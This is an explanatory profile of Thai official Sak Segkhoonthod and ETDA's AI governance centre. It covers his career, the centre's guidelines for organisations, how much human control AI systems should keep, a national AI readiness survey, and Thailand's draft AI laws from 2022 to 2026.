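# Sak Segkhoonthod on AI governance in Thailand and ASEAN

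## Who is Sak Segkhoonthod, and what is the AI governance centre he advises?

Sak Segkhoonthod is a Thai engineer and former head of Thailand's e-government agency who became a public voice of the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 he has spoken as a senior adviser at the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), the body under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society that oversees digital services and drafts AI rules. ETDA also counts him among the experts of its AI governance unit. AI governance means the rules, procedures and oversight that a state or organisation uses to keep its use of AI safe, fair and accountable. The unit opened in November 2022 as the AI Governance Clinic and was later renamed the AI Governance Center. Both names are abbreviated AIGC.

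His public record consists of a modest number of interviews, talks and press statements, many given on ETDA's behalf. His surname also appears in English-language sources as Segkhoontod and Segkhunthod.

### Career

Sak earned a doctorate in electronic systems engineering at Essex University in 1997. He began as a researcher in the network laboratory of the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), Thailand's state electronics institute. He played a key role in founding Government Information Technology Services in 2000 and became its director in 2005. In 2012 he became the first chief executive of the Electronic Government Agency (EGA). These dates come from *Dr. Sak Segkhoonthod*, an undated speaker's profile from the Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience at George Mason University in the United States. The profile also mentions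 his work as an adviser to the ASEAN CIO Association.

The EGA's job was to help other public bodies use information technology. In *Electronic Government Agency with National Agenda* (2016), an interview on the website of the technology company TCC Technology, Sak said ministries had used computers for years but "a central body with expertise in ICT is still lacking". He wanted the EGA to be that body. Its work included training, and in March 2017 he signed an agreement with the Office of the Civil Service Commission and the Thailand Professional Qualification Institute to raise officials' digital skills, according to The Nation's *EGA signs MoU for development of 'digital government' skills* (2017).

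A government decree in May 2018 widened the agency's duties, renamed it the Digital Government Development Agency (DGA) and placed it under the Office of the Prime Minister. Sak stayed on as president and chief executive. The DGA started with a two-year plan that included data exchange between government bodies, one-stop services for the public and open government data, according to the notice *Dr. Sak Segkhoonthod Leading New Thailand Digital Government Development Agency*. Sak was then vice president of the International Academy of CIO (IAC), which issued the notice.

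He left the DGA sometime between May 2018 and November 2022. He was running the agency after the decree of May 2018, and by 3 November 2022 ETDA had announced him as its senior adviser. Supot Tiarawut, who came from Chulalongkorn University, has since held the DGA post, according to *Supot Tiarawut (Dr)*, an undated profile from the International Institute of Communications (IIC).

It is also uncertain whether Sak still holds the ETDA post in December 2026. IIC's profile, *Sak Segkhoonthod (Dr)*, and ETDA's list of the centre's experts both give his title as senior adviser, but neither is dated. His latest dated statement on AI is from June 2025, when The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* identified him as senior adviser and reported his view that the country needs an AI law.

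### Why ETDA set up the AIGC

ETDA originally worked on electronic transactions. In slides for the press, ETDA (2023) grouped its work into four areas: digital infrastructure, governance of digital services, adoption of digital technology, and the skills of workers and the public. Some of this work is legal drafting, such as a full rewrite of the Electronic Transactions Act, which the agency opened to a public hearing in May 2026 and the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins describes in *Thailand Set to Overhaul Its E-Transactions Framework* (2026). Some is closer to consumer protection. ETDA's complaint centre received more than 4,710 complaints about online platforms in 2025, according to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches 'Awakening Digital Literacy Creator 2026' to Elevate Thailand's Digital Immunity*.

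AI became part of this remit through a national AI plan for 2022 to 2027, which the Cabinet approved in 2022. One of the plan's strategies concerned governance, law and social responsibility. In The Story Thailand's *ETDA to launch Thailand's first AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) on Nov 8* (2022), ETDA presented the AIGC as part of its preparation for the plan. By then it was working with NECTEC on two studies, one of the AI standards Thailand would need and one of ways to assess AI-based software.

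ETDA's executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, argued at the launch that governments around the world were writing policies and standards for AI. The case for a Thai centre also rested on the 2021 Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights and Canada's International Development Research Centre, which ranked Thailand 59th of 160 countries. The Story Thailand's *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector* (2022) reported that Thailand's score of 52.63 was above the world average of 47.42, but that the country fell below average on governance and ethics. ETDA also had an economic motive, as it expected safer digital services to reassure foreign investors.

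The launch took place on 8 November 2022. The programme gave Sak the opening lecture, on why Thailand needed AI governance and what form it should take, and had him moderate a panel on AI in medicine. He also set out the centre's four tasks:

- to develop a framework for AI governance in electronic transactions that suits Thailand and matches international standards;
- to advise the parties involved on AI policy and governance;
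- to produce and spread information and research on the responsible use of AI;
- to build a network of Thai and foreign experts.

ETDA lists the same four missions on the centre's web page in nearly the same words, so Sak was presenting the agency's brief. The list is therefore weak evidence of any view specific to him. Its wording also ties the framework and the advice to electronic transactions, which are ETDA's legal remit. In practice the centre has worked more broadly, starting with hospitals.

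Healthcare came first because doctors were already using AI to screen, diagnose and treat patients. On the day of the launch, ETDA signed an agreement with NECTEC and two public health agencies, the Department of Medical Services and the Department of Health Service Support. They agreed to write a national governance framework and policy guidelines for medical AI, and to share their knowledge of the technology.

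Asked about the centre's strength, Sak cited its people. He said specialists in healthcare, finance, business and education "come together as consultants" in an International Policy Advisory Panel, so that the AIGC could deal with technology and governance while protecting users' rights. He had made a similar argument for the EGA, that a central pool of expertise could serve bodies that lacked their own. ETDA's page lists nine members of the panel, which makes recommendations but has no regulatory power. Seven are at foreign institutions, including Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich, who was chairing the panel by June 2026; Kerstin Vokinger of the University of Zurich, who works on law and medicine; and Stefaan Verhulst of the GovLab at New York University.

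### What the centre does, and Sak's place in it

Most of the AIGC's visible work is advice, teaching and written guidance, such as its 2023 Guideline for Executives. According to ETDA's page, the centre advised and trained staff at Thai Life Insurance and taught in-house trainers at SCG, a large industrial group. It also spoke to the medical faculty of Chulalongkorn University about bringing AI into its work, to banks about AI governance, and to senior administrators at Silpakorn University about AI in education. In 2024 it signed a cooperation agreement with a South Korean agency for the AI industry. These examples come from ETDA's own news items, which show whom the centre reached but give little evidence of whether a bank or a hospital then changed how it used AI.

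The same caution applies to the numbers. *AI Governance Center* (2025), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, reports that the centre reached more than 20,000 participants in 2024. Thailand's national contact point supplied the entry, and the total combines formal courses, including an executive programme, with looser "knowledge sharing". The entry also lists an AI Readiness Scan, a tool for assessing risk, and a sandbox (a controlled setting for trials) that had so far been used only to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

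Sak is a senior adviser for digital transformation at ETDA and an expert fellow at the AIGC. Chaichana Mitrpant has headed ETDA for as long as the centre has existed, and Rojana Lamlert is the centre's director. Sak is listed first among 21 fellows, who include law lecturers, computer scientists, physicians and company founders. Fellows carry out and publish research, promote awareness of AI governance, help to develop courses and provide consultation. The role gives Sak a platform and probably some influence over content, though outsiders cannot see how much. It does not give him authority to issue guidelines or rules, and a document from ETDA or the AIGC does not necessarily state his opinion.

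### From the AIGC to the AIGPC

In June 2026 ETDA announced that the AIGC would become the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC). Rojana explained the change in a press release, Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026), saying that organisations had moved on from asking what AI governance is to asking how to carry it out. The new centre is meant to help them throughout the life of an AI system, from first checking readiness, to analysing risks and impacts, to monitoring the system once it is in use. It is also meant to help neighbouring countries adapt AI governance to their own laws and infrastructure without copying any one country's model.

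ETDA also wants UNESCO to recognise the AIGPC as a Category 2 centre, an institute that a member state funds and runs under UNESCO's auspices. Feasibility studies, committee reviews and UNESCO's own evaluation will take until early 2028, and the outcome is undecided. The "regional hub" that ETDA's publicity repeatedly mentions is still an aim.

The agency used its second AI Governance Week, from 29 June to 3 July 2026, to promote the change. The digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, said that Thailand should help set the direction of AI governance in the region as well as receive guidance from abroad. He cited high world rankings, including 11th place for the effectiveness of AI governance, according to ETDA's press release of 29 June 2026. The categories differ from those of the 2021 index, so the two sets of figures cannot show improvement over time. The week also included practical work,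 such as a contest for banks in red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. More than 1,000 people attended in person and more than 24,000 watched online, according to a ThaiPR.NET release of 21 July 2026.

By 18 November 2026 the Thai press was treating the AIGPC as an existing body. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) lists four missions for it. Three continue work Sak described in 2022: guidelines and tools, training, and advice to organisations. The fourth, monitoring AI risks and AI laws, replaces the expert network on his list. ETDA also plans a "Governance Sandbox". The centre's role is shifting towards supervision, although none of the four missions lets it penalise anyone.

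### The four levels of the work

ETDA divides AI governance in Thailand into four levels, and the AIGC has a different role in each. The Thaiger reported the scheme in June 2025, in the same article that quoted Sak, but credited it to the agency, not to him.

Cooperation with other countries is at the top. It follows UNESCO's principles on AI and aims to raise Thailand's standing, and it includes the advisory panel and the bid for UNESCO recognition.

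The second level consists of sectoral regulators, each of which oversees policy in a single field, such as health or finance. ETDA works with the bodies that know the field, as it did with the health departments in 2022, and does not replace the regulators. In July 2026, ETDA was drafting a governance framework and ethical standards for AI in schools with two state education bodies, UNICEF Thailand and Silpakorn University, according to the Thai news outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026).

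The third level is organisations, which have to put governance into practice internally. Most of the AIGC's guidelines, tools and courses are for them.

The fourth level is the individual, whom ETDA wants to reach through AI literacy. When ETDA launched a digital literacy programme in June 2026, Chaichana said that people of all ages now use AI, and that the difficulty is using it with understanding and responsibility.

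## What do the guidelines he promotes ask an organisation to do?

The guidelines that Sak promotes turn Thailand's national principles for AI into tasks for managers. The principles are older than the AIGC. เกียรติสิน, จันสุทธิรางกูร and colleagues, in *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline*, set out six of them, and the Cabinet approved the document in 2021. The four named contributors all came from Mahidol University's engineering faculty, and Sak was not one of them. The principles are:

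- competitiveness and sustainable development, meaning that AI should bring lasting benefits to people, the economy and the environment;
- laws, ethics and international standards, including respect for human rights and design that leaves decisions to people;
- transparency and accountability, so that others can explain and trace what a system did, and everyone from researcher to user answers for their own part;
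- security and privacy, including a way for people to intervene when a system may affect them;
- fairness, which covers reducing bias and being able to prove that important decisions were fair;
- reliability, or whether people can depend on the results.

The document then lists 39 management processes, 28 of them for researchers, developers and service providers. Few organisations seem to have adopted it. Thailand's contact point reported in *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy catalogue, that widespread implementation of the ethics guideline "remains limited".

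ETDA published the Guideline for Executives in 2023 as a more practical, voluntary guide for organisations' leaders. Sak was promoting it by June 2024, according to The Reporter Asia's *ETDA Promotes Ethical AI Use in Thailand* (2024). There is no evidence that he wrote it, and the English slides, ETDA's *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive*, credit the AIGC team. The slides divide AI governance into structure, strategy and operation.

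A hospital that wants to use AI to screen patients for diabetic eye disease shows how the three parts fit together. The example is not ETDA's, but the technology exists. In a blog post about an ETDA conference, Google (2024) mentioned AI tools that help medical staff with such screening.

### Structure: who is responsible

The organisation starts by setting up a governance council. ETDA suggests including a senior executive with the power to set direction and provide resources, along with people from the legal or compliance, business and technical teams. A regulator or outside expert can join if necessary. Membership can vary with the organisation's size, staff and risks, and an existing ethics board or compliance team can take on the work. Small firms, which Sak has encouraged to use AI for customer service and personnel management, would need that flexibility because many would struggle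 to staff a separate council.

The council works in a cycle of direction, monitoring and evaluation. It sets the AI strategy and policies and decides how to manage the risks. It then checks whether the systems achieve their purpose, comply with the law and the ethics principles, and stay within the level of risk the organisation has accepted. Later it evaluates the overall results and tells staff and other affected people what it plans to improve.

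ETDA also separates strategic roles from implementation. Senior managers approve goals and policies and oversee compliance, while other staff prepare data, build and test models, and maintain security. Training should cover business, technology and compliance, with subjects such as AI project management, machine learning and legal duties.

In the hospital, a deputy director could chair the council, with an eye specialist, a nurse from the diabetes clinic, an IT manager and a lawyer as members. The council might be hard to keep going. ETDA's *AI Readiness Measurement* (2024), a national survey with a separate analysis of healthcare, lists frequent job changes among executives as one obstacle, because they disrupt the continuity of AI work.

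### Strategy: what to use AI for, and at what risk

ETDA's strategy has four steps. The organisation identifies where AI could add value, ranks the possible uses by importance and readiness, plans the data it will need, and draws up a roadmap with a prototype. The AIGC supports this work with a readiness assessment, a planning canvas for individual uses and a risk assessment.

The organisation then compares the risks with its "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to accept. ETDA's examples of risks include cyberattacks, poor data, unfair treatment and loss of reputation. For a method, the slides refer to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to ISO/IEC 23894:2023, which extends an international standard on risk management to AI. ETDA requires the organisation to comply with the law and the ethics principles but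 otherwise lets it decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company could follow every step and still accept a risk that its customers would refuse.

The hospital would start with a medical problem, such as patients who wait too long for an eye examination. It would need good retinal photographs and probably a trial in one clinic. The most serious risk is a missed case, because diabetic eye disease can permanently damage sight. The system might also perform worse on patients unlike those in its training data. According to ETDA's survey report, Thailand lacks measures for testing medical AI on Thai patients, and it is unclear who is responsible. The slides do not fill this gap, as they set no minimum accuracy and give no method for choosing one.

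### How much control people should keep

Part of managing risk is deciding how far people should control the system. ETDA distinguishes three levels.

| Level | Who decides | ETDA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | People make all decisions, and AI only provides information or recommendations | AI that helps doctors diagnose disease |
| Human over the loop | AI can act automatically, but people can intervene or stop it | Image recognition for product inspection, which staff can pause after an error |
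| Human out of the loop | AI can act automatically, and people cannot intervene or stop it | Chatbots, and product recommendations based on customers' behaviour |

The choice may depend on the level of risk, the severity of the possible harm, whether anyone can remedy that harm, and whether human intervention is feasible.

ETDA's own example would put the hospital in the top row of the table, with a doctor deciding each case. Doctors should keep that decision even for patients who appear healthy, at least until the trial shows how often the system misses disease. Letting the system clear those patients by itself would save more of the specialists' time, but the four factors count against it. A missed case may lead to permanent harm, and a doctor has time to look at a photograph before the patient needs an answer.

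### Operation: from design to retirement

The operational part of the guideline covers every stage of a system's life, and the council oversees each one. Staff design the solution, prepare the data, build the model and put it into use, then monitor and evaluate it. They retire the model if it no longer serves its purpose.

ETDA also expects the organisation to tell people when they are dealing with AI, what the system can and cannot do, and what its decisions may mean for them. The organisation should give users a channel for reporting problems. It should also tell them how to stop the AI function "if allowed", a qualifier that lets the organisation decide whether users can opt out.

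The hospital would tell patients that software had examined their photographs and how to ask for a doctor's opinion. Nurses would need an easy way to report blurred images and wrong referrals. Staff would also have to recheck the system after a change such as a new camera, because a model that worked well in the trial may do worse on different images.

### Should chatbots be out of the loop?

ETDA classes chatbots as human-out-of-the-loop, whatever their use. That is reasonable for a shop's chatbot that gives opening hours, where a wrong answer does the customer little harm, but harder to defend for one that gives medical or financial advice. ETDA does not apply its four factors to such a chatbot, and the test that follows is not ETDA's.

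The AIGC's *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* (2024) provides the best evidence on risk and severity. In one example, a user asks for share tips and gets a convincing recommendation to invest in a company that does not exist. In another, a patient with stomach pain is advised to take an antacid, although the problem is in the pancreas and the wrong treatment could make it worse. The AIGC concludes that AI output cannot replace an expert's opinion, especially in law and medicine. The difficulty of remedying such harm supports the same conclusion, because the investor may never recover the money and late treatment may not undo the damage.

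Of the four factors, only feasibility favours automation, because a chatbot can answer many people at once and no bank or hospital could have a professional approve every reply. But staff could block certain questions, pass a worrying conversation to a nurse or financial adviser, or switch the service off. Together, the factors support at least this much control, which ETDA calls human over the loop. For a diagnosis or a personal investment recommendation, they support leaving the decision to a qualified person.

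ETDA's definition describes a system that people cannot stop, which conflicts with the ethics guideline's principle of human intervention. ETDA may only mean that nobody reviews each answer, but an executive who read the definition literally could approve a service with no means of shutting it down. Two of the ethics guideline's warnings about security also concern chatbots. Microsoft's Tay went offline within 16 hours, after users had taught it to post offensive messages, and attackers used another company's chatbot to reach more than 100,000 card records from Sears and Delta.

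A firm that gives investment advice would also need to consult guidance from its own regulator, SEC Thailand. The regulator's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026), revised in August 2026, covers AI in the capital market.

### The generative AI guideline and the choice of vendors

The AIGC was more careful about human control in its guideline on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content on request. The guideline recommends that organisations decide how much to involve humans based on the risk and the possible harm. The digital ministry and ETDA issued it on 30 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations*. Sak told the Bangkok Post that the centre had received many questions about whether it was legal and ethical to use tools such as ChatGPT.

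There is better evidence of his involvement in this document. The last page credits the AIGC with preparing it and lists six people, with Sak first and Rojana Lamlert second. The list does not show who wrote which part, and the order may only reflect seniority.

The guideline keeps the division into structure, strategy and operation and adds material specific to generative AI. It takes 12 risks from a NIST document, including invented facts, leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright, and suggests nine ways to manage them. Two worked examples show how the advice changes with the use:

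- A company's personnel chatbot invents staff benefits and reveals one employee's data to another. The AIGC recommends a button for reporting bad answers, improvements based on those reports, and tighter control over the data that the chatbot can reach.
- A bank uses AI to write credit card advertisements. Here the AIGC wants a person to accept or reject the content, and marketing staff to check it before it reaches customers.

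The bank can catch a mistake before anyone sees it, but the chatbot's mistakes are found only after an employee has read the answer. Limiting the chatbot's access to data is therefore a more important safeguard than the feedback button, which cannot undo a leak.

The AIGC also describes three ways to adopt generative AI. An organisation can buy a ready-made product, adapt an existing model with its own data, or train a new model from scratch. Training a new model takes the most money, equipment and skill. The AIGC's example is a fund manager that builds a Thai-language model to recommend financial products, which is close to the advice chatbot tested above.

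An organisation that buys a ready-made product depends heavily on the vendor. At a seminar in late 2024, Sak advised organisations to consider vendors whose terms and policies support AI governance and ethics, as the Bangkok Post (2024) reported. This is a sensible first check, but terms of service only record what the vendor promises. Under the guideline, organisations should also assess the risks of outside tools, models and datasets, compare those risks with their own risk policy and keep monitoring performance. The hospital, for example, should find out whether the vendor may reuse its patients' photographs and test the product on its own images before relying on it.

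All of this is soft law, meaning guidance without legal penalties. The AIGC states that an organisation breaks no law by ignoring the guideline or adopting only parts of it.

### The guidelines that were due to follow

In June 2024 ETDA was planning guidelines on generative AI, AI roadmaps, procurement and job redesign, as well as criteria for evaluating large language models, according to The Reporter Asia. The generative AI guideline came out that October, but it is much less certain whether the other three guidelines did.

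A press report in November 2024 quoted Sak as saying that ETDA had already introduced guidelines on procurement, roadmaps and job redesign. Weeks later, he told the Bangkok Post that the agency was still working on procurement. A later Bangkok Post article, available through Magzter, names only the Guideline for Executives and the generative AI guideline as launched, and mentions plans for up to 50 guidelines, tools or checklists. The November statement was therefore probably premature or misreported, and the three guidelines have no confirmed publication date. Procurement is the most important gap, because it is where an organisation could turn Sak's advice on vendors into contract conditions.

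### What the readiness survey shows

At the same seminar, Sak cited the *AI Readiness Measurement 2024*, a survey by ETDA and the National Science and Technology Development Agency. The researchers approached 3,758 public and private organisations in ten sectors, and 580 responded. They also held focus groups with 31 organisations. ETDA dates the survey to July and August 2024, while Bangkok Post's *Survey says strong appetite to adopt AI among Thai firms* also includes September.

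| Use of AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already using it | 15.2% (86 organisations) | 17.8% (103) |
| Planning or considering it | 56.6% (320) | 73.3% (425) |
| No current need | 28.2% (159) | 8.9% (52) |

The rise in actual use is weak evidence of a trend, because two random samples of this size could easily differ by 2.6 percentage points by chance. Also, only about 15% of the organisations approached in 2024 replied, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to reply. The increase in organisations planning to use AI is too large to be chance, but it measures intentions. ETDA's slides label this group "plan to use AI" in Thai and "Under Consideration" in English.

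Sak also cited two figures on ethics, which cover only the 103 organisations that already used AI. Of these, 16.5% (about 17) had built AI ethics into their operations, and 43.7% were beginning to consider how to do so. The remaining 40% or so either did not know that Thailand had AI ethics principles or knew of them and had not applied them. The Bangkok Post wrongly presented the 16.5% and 43.7% as shares of all organisations.

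Other results relate more closely to what the Guideline for Executives recommends. Only 14% of the AI users had a system for collecting feedback from people inside and outside the organisation, and 41% had done nothing to communicate the effects of their AI. Their average readiness score rose from 45.3% in 2023 to 55.1% in 2024. Governance scored 46.9%, the second lowest of the five areas that make up the total.

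A year after the Guideline for Executives came out, most of the AI users who replied to the survey had not yet put the national ethics principles into practice. The published results do not measure the guidelines' effect. They do not compare organisations that used the Guideline for Executives with those that did not, and they give no ethics figure for 2023. The generative AI guideline did not exist when the survey took place. An organisation may also have adopted ethical rules because of a foreign parent company, a regulator or an important customer.

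The 2024 edition of ETDA's survey appears to be the latest. *Data quality concerns a barrier to adoption of AI* (Leea-nguansuk, 2025) reported figures of 18% and 73% in June 2025, which match the 2024 results. Two other government projects appeared in July 2026. One is a new AI readiness index from the higher education ministry and its partners, described in Khaosod English's sponsored article *Thailand's First AI Readiness Index* (2026). The other is a survey of digital businesses, described in Thairath Online's *Thailand Digital Outlook 2026 Survey Shows Thai Digital Sector Readiness Rising* (2026). Neither is a new edition of ETDA's survey, so their scores cannot measure progress since 2024 among the organisations ETDA surveyed.

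## Does he think Thailand needs an AI law?

At a seminar in late 2024, Sak called AI "the second era of digital transformation" and said its benefits exceeded its risks, provided that people used it with responsible governance. The Bangkok Post's report of the talk lists the risks as bias, ethically sensitive uses, privacy, security and copyright, particularly with generative AI. An organisation can do much to prevent such harms, so it makes sense that his remedy was better management, which ETDA's guidelines also offer.

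His view on legislation is less clear. In November 2024 he expected Thailand to wait four or five years for an AI law. In June 2025 he said the country needed one.

### The drafts of 2022 and 2023

Thailand already had two draft AI laws when he made the first of these statements. The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission, which is also part of the digital ministry, published a draft royal decree in 2022. The government can issue a royal decree under an existing Act without a new vote in parliament. In *Navigating Thailand's AI Law*, Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat describe this draft as the stricter of the two. It would have required operators of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for surveillance, to register with the government and meet safety standards. It would also have banned some uses of AI and set penalties.

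ETDA's own draft, an Act to promote AI innovation, followed in 2023. It provided for sandboxes, data sharing between government and business, and standard contract terms. It also included a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when nobody could identify who was responsible.

Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat, researchers at the Thailand Development Research Institute, saw the two drafts as a choice between regulating AI and promoting it. The National AI Committee had leaned towards promotion in 2022, when it resolved that regulation should be flexible and not hold back progress.

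### Why he expected to wait

In an interview with the regulatory news service MLex at a conference in Gwangju, South Korea, Sak was asked about the timing of a law and answered, "I would say four or five years later." *Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush* (Yoo, 2024) reports that Thailand had been close to adopting a mainly regulatory law only months before. Sak attributed the change to generative AI, whose abilities had surprised the world and altered the international debate about regulation.

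Investment was the other part of the explanation. Microsoft, Huawei and other companies had announced large data centres in Thailand, and Sak argued that the country was a "perfect location" because Singapore lacked the land and energy for more of them. He expected the projects to improve Thai people's skills, especially their language skills, which would help tourism.

The connection between data centres and the law is fairly loose. Yoo presents the policy shift as following the investment rush, but doesn't quote Sak as saying that a law would have driven the companies away. A data centre can also serve customers abroad, so rules on how Thai hospitals or banks use AI need not decide where a company builds. And the committee already preferred promotion in 2022, well before these investments.

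Later in 2024 Sak gave the Bangkok Post a more general reason for waiting. He said the technology was changing quickly and "overregulating it could disrupt the ecosystem". He now thought a law might come "in the next few years", which was vaguer than his earlier estimate but compatible with it. Meanwhile the authorities could use existing laws on personal data, intellectual property and computer crime, and regulators in fields such as healthcare were considering rules of their own.

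Existing law covers a good deal. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Comprehensive Policy* (2026) adds consumer protection, competition law and the general rules on compensation for wrongful acts. But much of this applies only after something has gone wrong. Older laws can also hinder useful AI. For example, the Transport Ministry's regulations did not provide for self-driving vehicles, which became one of the arguments for a new law.

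### What he said in June 2025

The government had returned to legislation by then. The prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, had announced that it was preparing Thailand's first AI law, according to the Bangkok Post's *AI has potential, but care needed*, an undated editorial apparently from early 2025. She said the law's main purpose was to strengthen businesses and the economy. The editorial objected that she had said nothing about protecting consumers, and asked whether the bill would override personal data law. On 2 May 2025 ETDA presented new draft principles and took comments until 9 June.

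*An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025), published on 28 June, paraphrases Sak as saying that Thailand had so far relied on soft law and needed an AI law to deal efficiently with the effects of a changing technology. The claim that Thailand "urgently" needs a law appears in the newspaper's subheading, but the article does not attribute that word to Sak.

ETDA planned to send the draft to the Cabinet by the end of July 2025 but missed that date. In March 2026, the principles had still not become a draft Act.

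### What the 2025 principles proposed

ETDA said in May 2025 that it had modelled the earlier drafts on European Union law and now needed to adapt them to Thai conditions. The two drafts would be the basis for a single law. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of the new approach.

The law would sort AI by risk and leave sectoral regulators to list the banned and high-risk uses in their own fields. A central agency would cover whatever fell outside those fields, and ETDA proposed the AIGC for this role instead of a new regulator. Providers of high-risk AI would have to manage risks and report serious incidents, and foreign providers would need a legal representative in Thailand. Organisations using high-risk AI would have to keep people in control of it, keep records and notify those whose rights it might affect.

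Another principle treated AI as a tool, so that a person or company would always be responsible for what the AI did. If a shop's purchasing software ordered 10,000 chairs instead of ten, the shop would normally have to honour the order, and could not refuse simply because the software was unpredictable. An exception would apply if the shop could not reasonably have foreseen the mistake and the seller knew, or could have known, that something was wrong.

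The principles also allowed for experiments in a sandbox, where a company could reuse personal data to develop AI that served the public interest. If the company acted in good faith, it would face no penalty for harm during the trial, though it might still have to pay compensation. Outside the sandbox, companies would have to label AI-generated content.

Eighty organisations, including Google and Microsoft, gave feedback. The Thaiger reported support for the balance between banning harmful uses and promoting innovation, along with several objections:

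- **Regulators' readiness.** Some respondents doubted that sectoral regulators could supervise AI efficiently. This is a serious problem for a law that leaves the lists of banned and high-risk uses to them. The central agency would help where a field had no regulator, but not necessarily where the regulator was weak. Finance has since made progress, with AI guidelines from the Bank of Thailand and the insurance regulator in 2025.
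- **The definition of AI.** Pochara Arayakarnkul, chief executive of Bluebik Group, warned that the wording could have large consequences. A broad definition might cover ordinary software, while a narrow one might miss harmful systems. Touchapon Kraisingkorn of Amity Group had a related concern about the risk categories and wanted objective criteria for them, such as the number of users and the possible damage.
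- **AI sovereignty.** This means a country's ability to develop and control AI without depending on foreign companies. ETDA's partial answer was that common benchmarks for Thai language models were under consideration. Benchmarks can show how well a Thai model works, but somebody still has to build it. State bodies did so in April 2026, when they unveiled ThaiLLM, a model that runs on a supercomputer in Thailand.

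### How the 2026 draft Act differs

ETDA held a consultation on a full draft AI Act from 9 July to 14 August 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 2 July as the draft's release date, but Baker McKenzie's *Thailand draft AI Act seven key implications* (2026) and other accounts give 9 July.

| Subject | 2025 principles | 2026 draft Act |
|---|---|---|
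| Banned uses | Regulators would write the list | The Act bans subliminal manipulation and large-scale unfair discrimination, and a national committee can add to the list |
| High-risk uses | Regulators would write the list | Royal decrees would name them, in fields such as health, energy and transport |
| Liability for harm | Depends largely on whether the company took proper care | Applies even without intent or negligence |
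| Foreign providers | Those with high-risk AI need a local representative | Those serving Thai users need a local coordinator or representative |
| Stopping a service | Regulators could order it themselves | The regulator needs the minister's approval and a court order |

The draft Act is stricter in most respects. It allows a royal decree to require registration or a licence for certain systems before use, which brings back an idea from 2022. Fines range from 1 million to 5 million baht. The national committee could also require companies to process data inside Thailand when their AI services are nationally important. That might ease the worry about sovereignty, but it would make foreign cloud services harder to use.

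The courts' role would give companies some protection, though accounts of that role differ. Tanaset (2026), in *Governance Meets Reality*, writes that ETDA itself could suspend a service or block a system. In the more detailed account from Tilleke & Gibbins, the regulator would ask a court to do so. Rajah & Tann's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026) finds that the draft does not clearly name a single regulator, so there is also some doubt about who would fill that role.

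The change in liability may matter most to ordinary people. If a patient lost their sight because a hospital's screening software missed an eye disease, the claim under the 2025 principles would probably depend on whether the provider or the hospital had been careful enough. Under the draft Act, the patient would not have to prove negligence, and the only defences would be an event beyond anyone's control, the victim's own conduct, or compliance with an official order. This would make compensation easier to win and put the cost on those best able to test the software. It could also discourage a hospital from using a system that finds more disease than its doctors do, because even a careful hospital might have to pay for the cases the system missed.

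The labeling rules are more specific than before. Developers of systems that produce images, audio or video would have to embed machine-readable marks. People who publish AI-generated content would have to disclose it in certain cases, including elections, investments, the properties of food or drugs, and impersonation.

Rajah & Tann criticised the draft for giving little guidance on what counts as adequate prevention, since it left much of the detail to later decrees and sectoral rules. Pachara Naripthaphan made a more basic objection in September, in PostToday's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026), that Thailand need not rush into a strict law and should use existing laws first. Sak had argued much the same in late 2024. The draft also had support. The Active, a news site run by the broadcaster Thai PBS, reported that a national human rights assembly in August discussed promoting it as a way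 to assess risks and decide who is responsible.

### Where the draft stands

The draft had not become law by December 2026, and it had probably not reached parliament. After the consultation, ETDA has to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text. The ministry then asks the Cabinet to approve it in principle. On 18 November, Post Today still described the Act as a draft that ETDA was trying to advance.

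The Cabinet's list of bills also supports this. On 20 October, the Cabinet reviewed 39 bills it had already approved, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026). The article names a bill on electronic transactions but not the AI Act. This is not conclusive, because the article names only nine of the 32 bills then before parliament.

In July Rajah & Tann expected the law to pass and come into force in six to 24 months. At the latest, that would be the middle of 2028, a few months before the earliest date implied by Sak's "four or five years". His estimate of when Thailand would have a law may therefore turn out to be only slightly too long. But Yoo also reported him as saying that Thailand was unlikely to pursue legislation during those years, and ETDA resumed work on it within six months.

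### Why his answer changed

Sak may have changed his mind. In late 2024 he gave the speed of technological change as a reason to wait, and in June 2025 he cited the effects of a changing technology as a reason to legislate. But he has not described any change of view. He did not say in 2024 that Thailand should never have an AI law, so the two positions differ mainly over timing.

The proposed law had also changed. In 2024 he objected to overregulation, and the 2025 principles were more flexible than the 2022 decree. They left the risk lists to regulators who knew each field and protected companies that experimented in good faith. He could have supported them without giving up his earlier concern. But ETDA's 2023 draft had already promoted innovation and included sandboxes, and he still expected a wait of several years. His opinion of the stricter 2026 draft would help settle the question,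 but he has made no known public statement about it.

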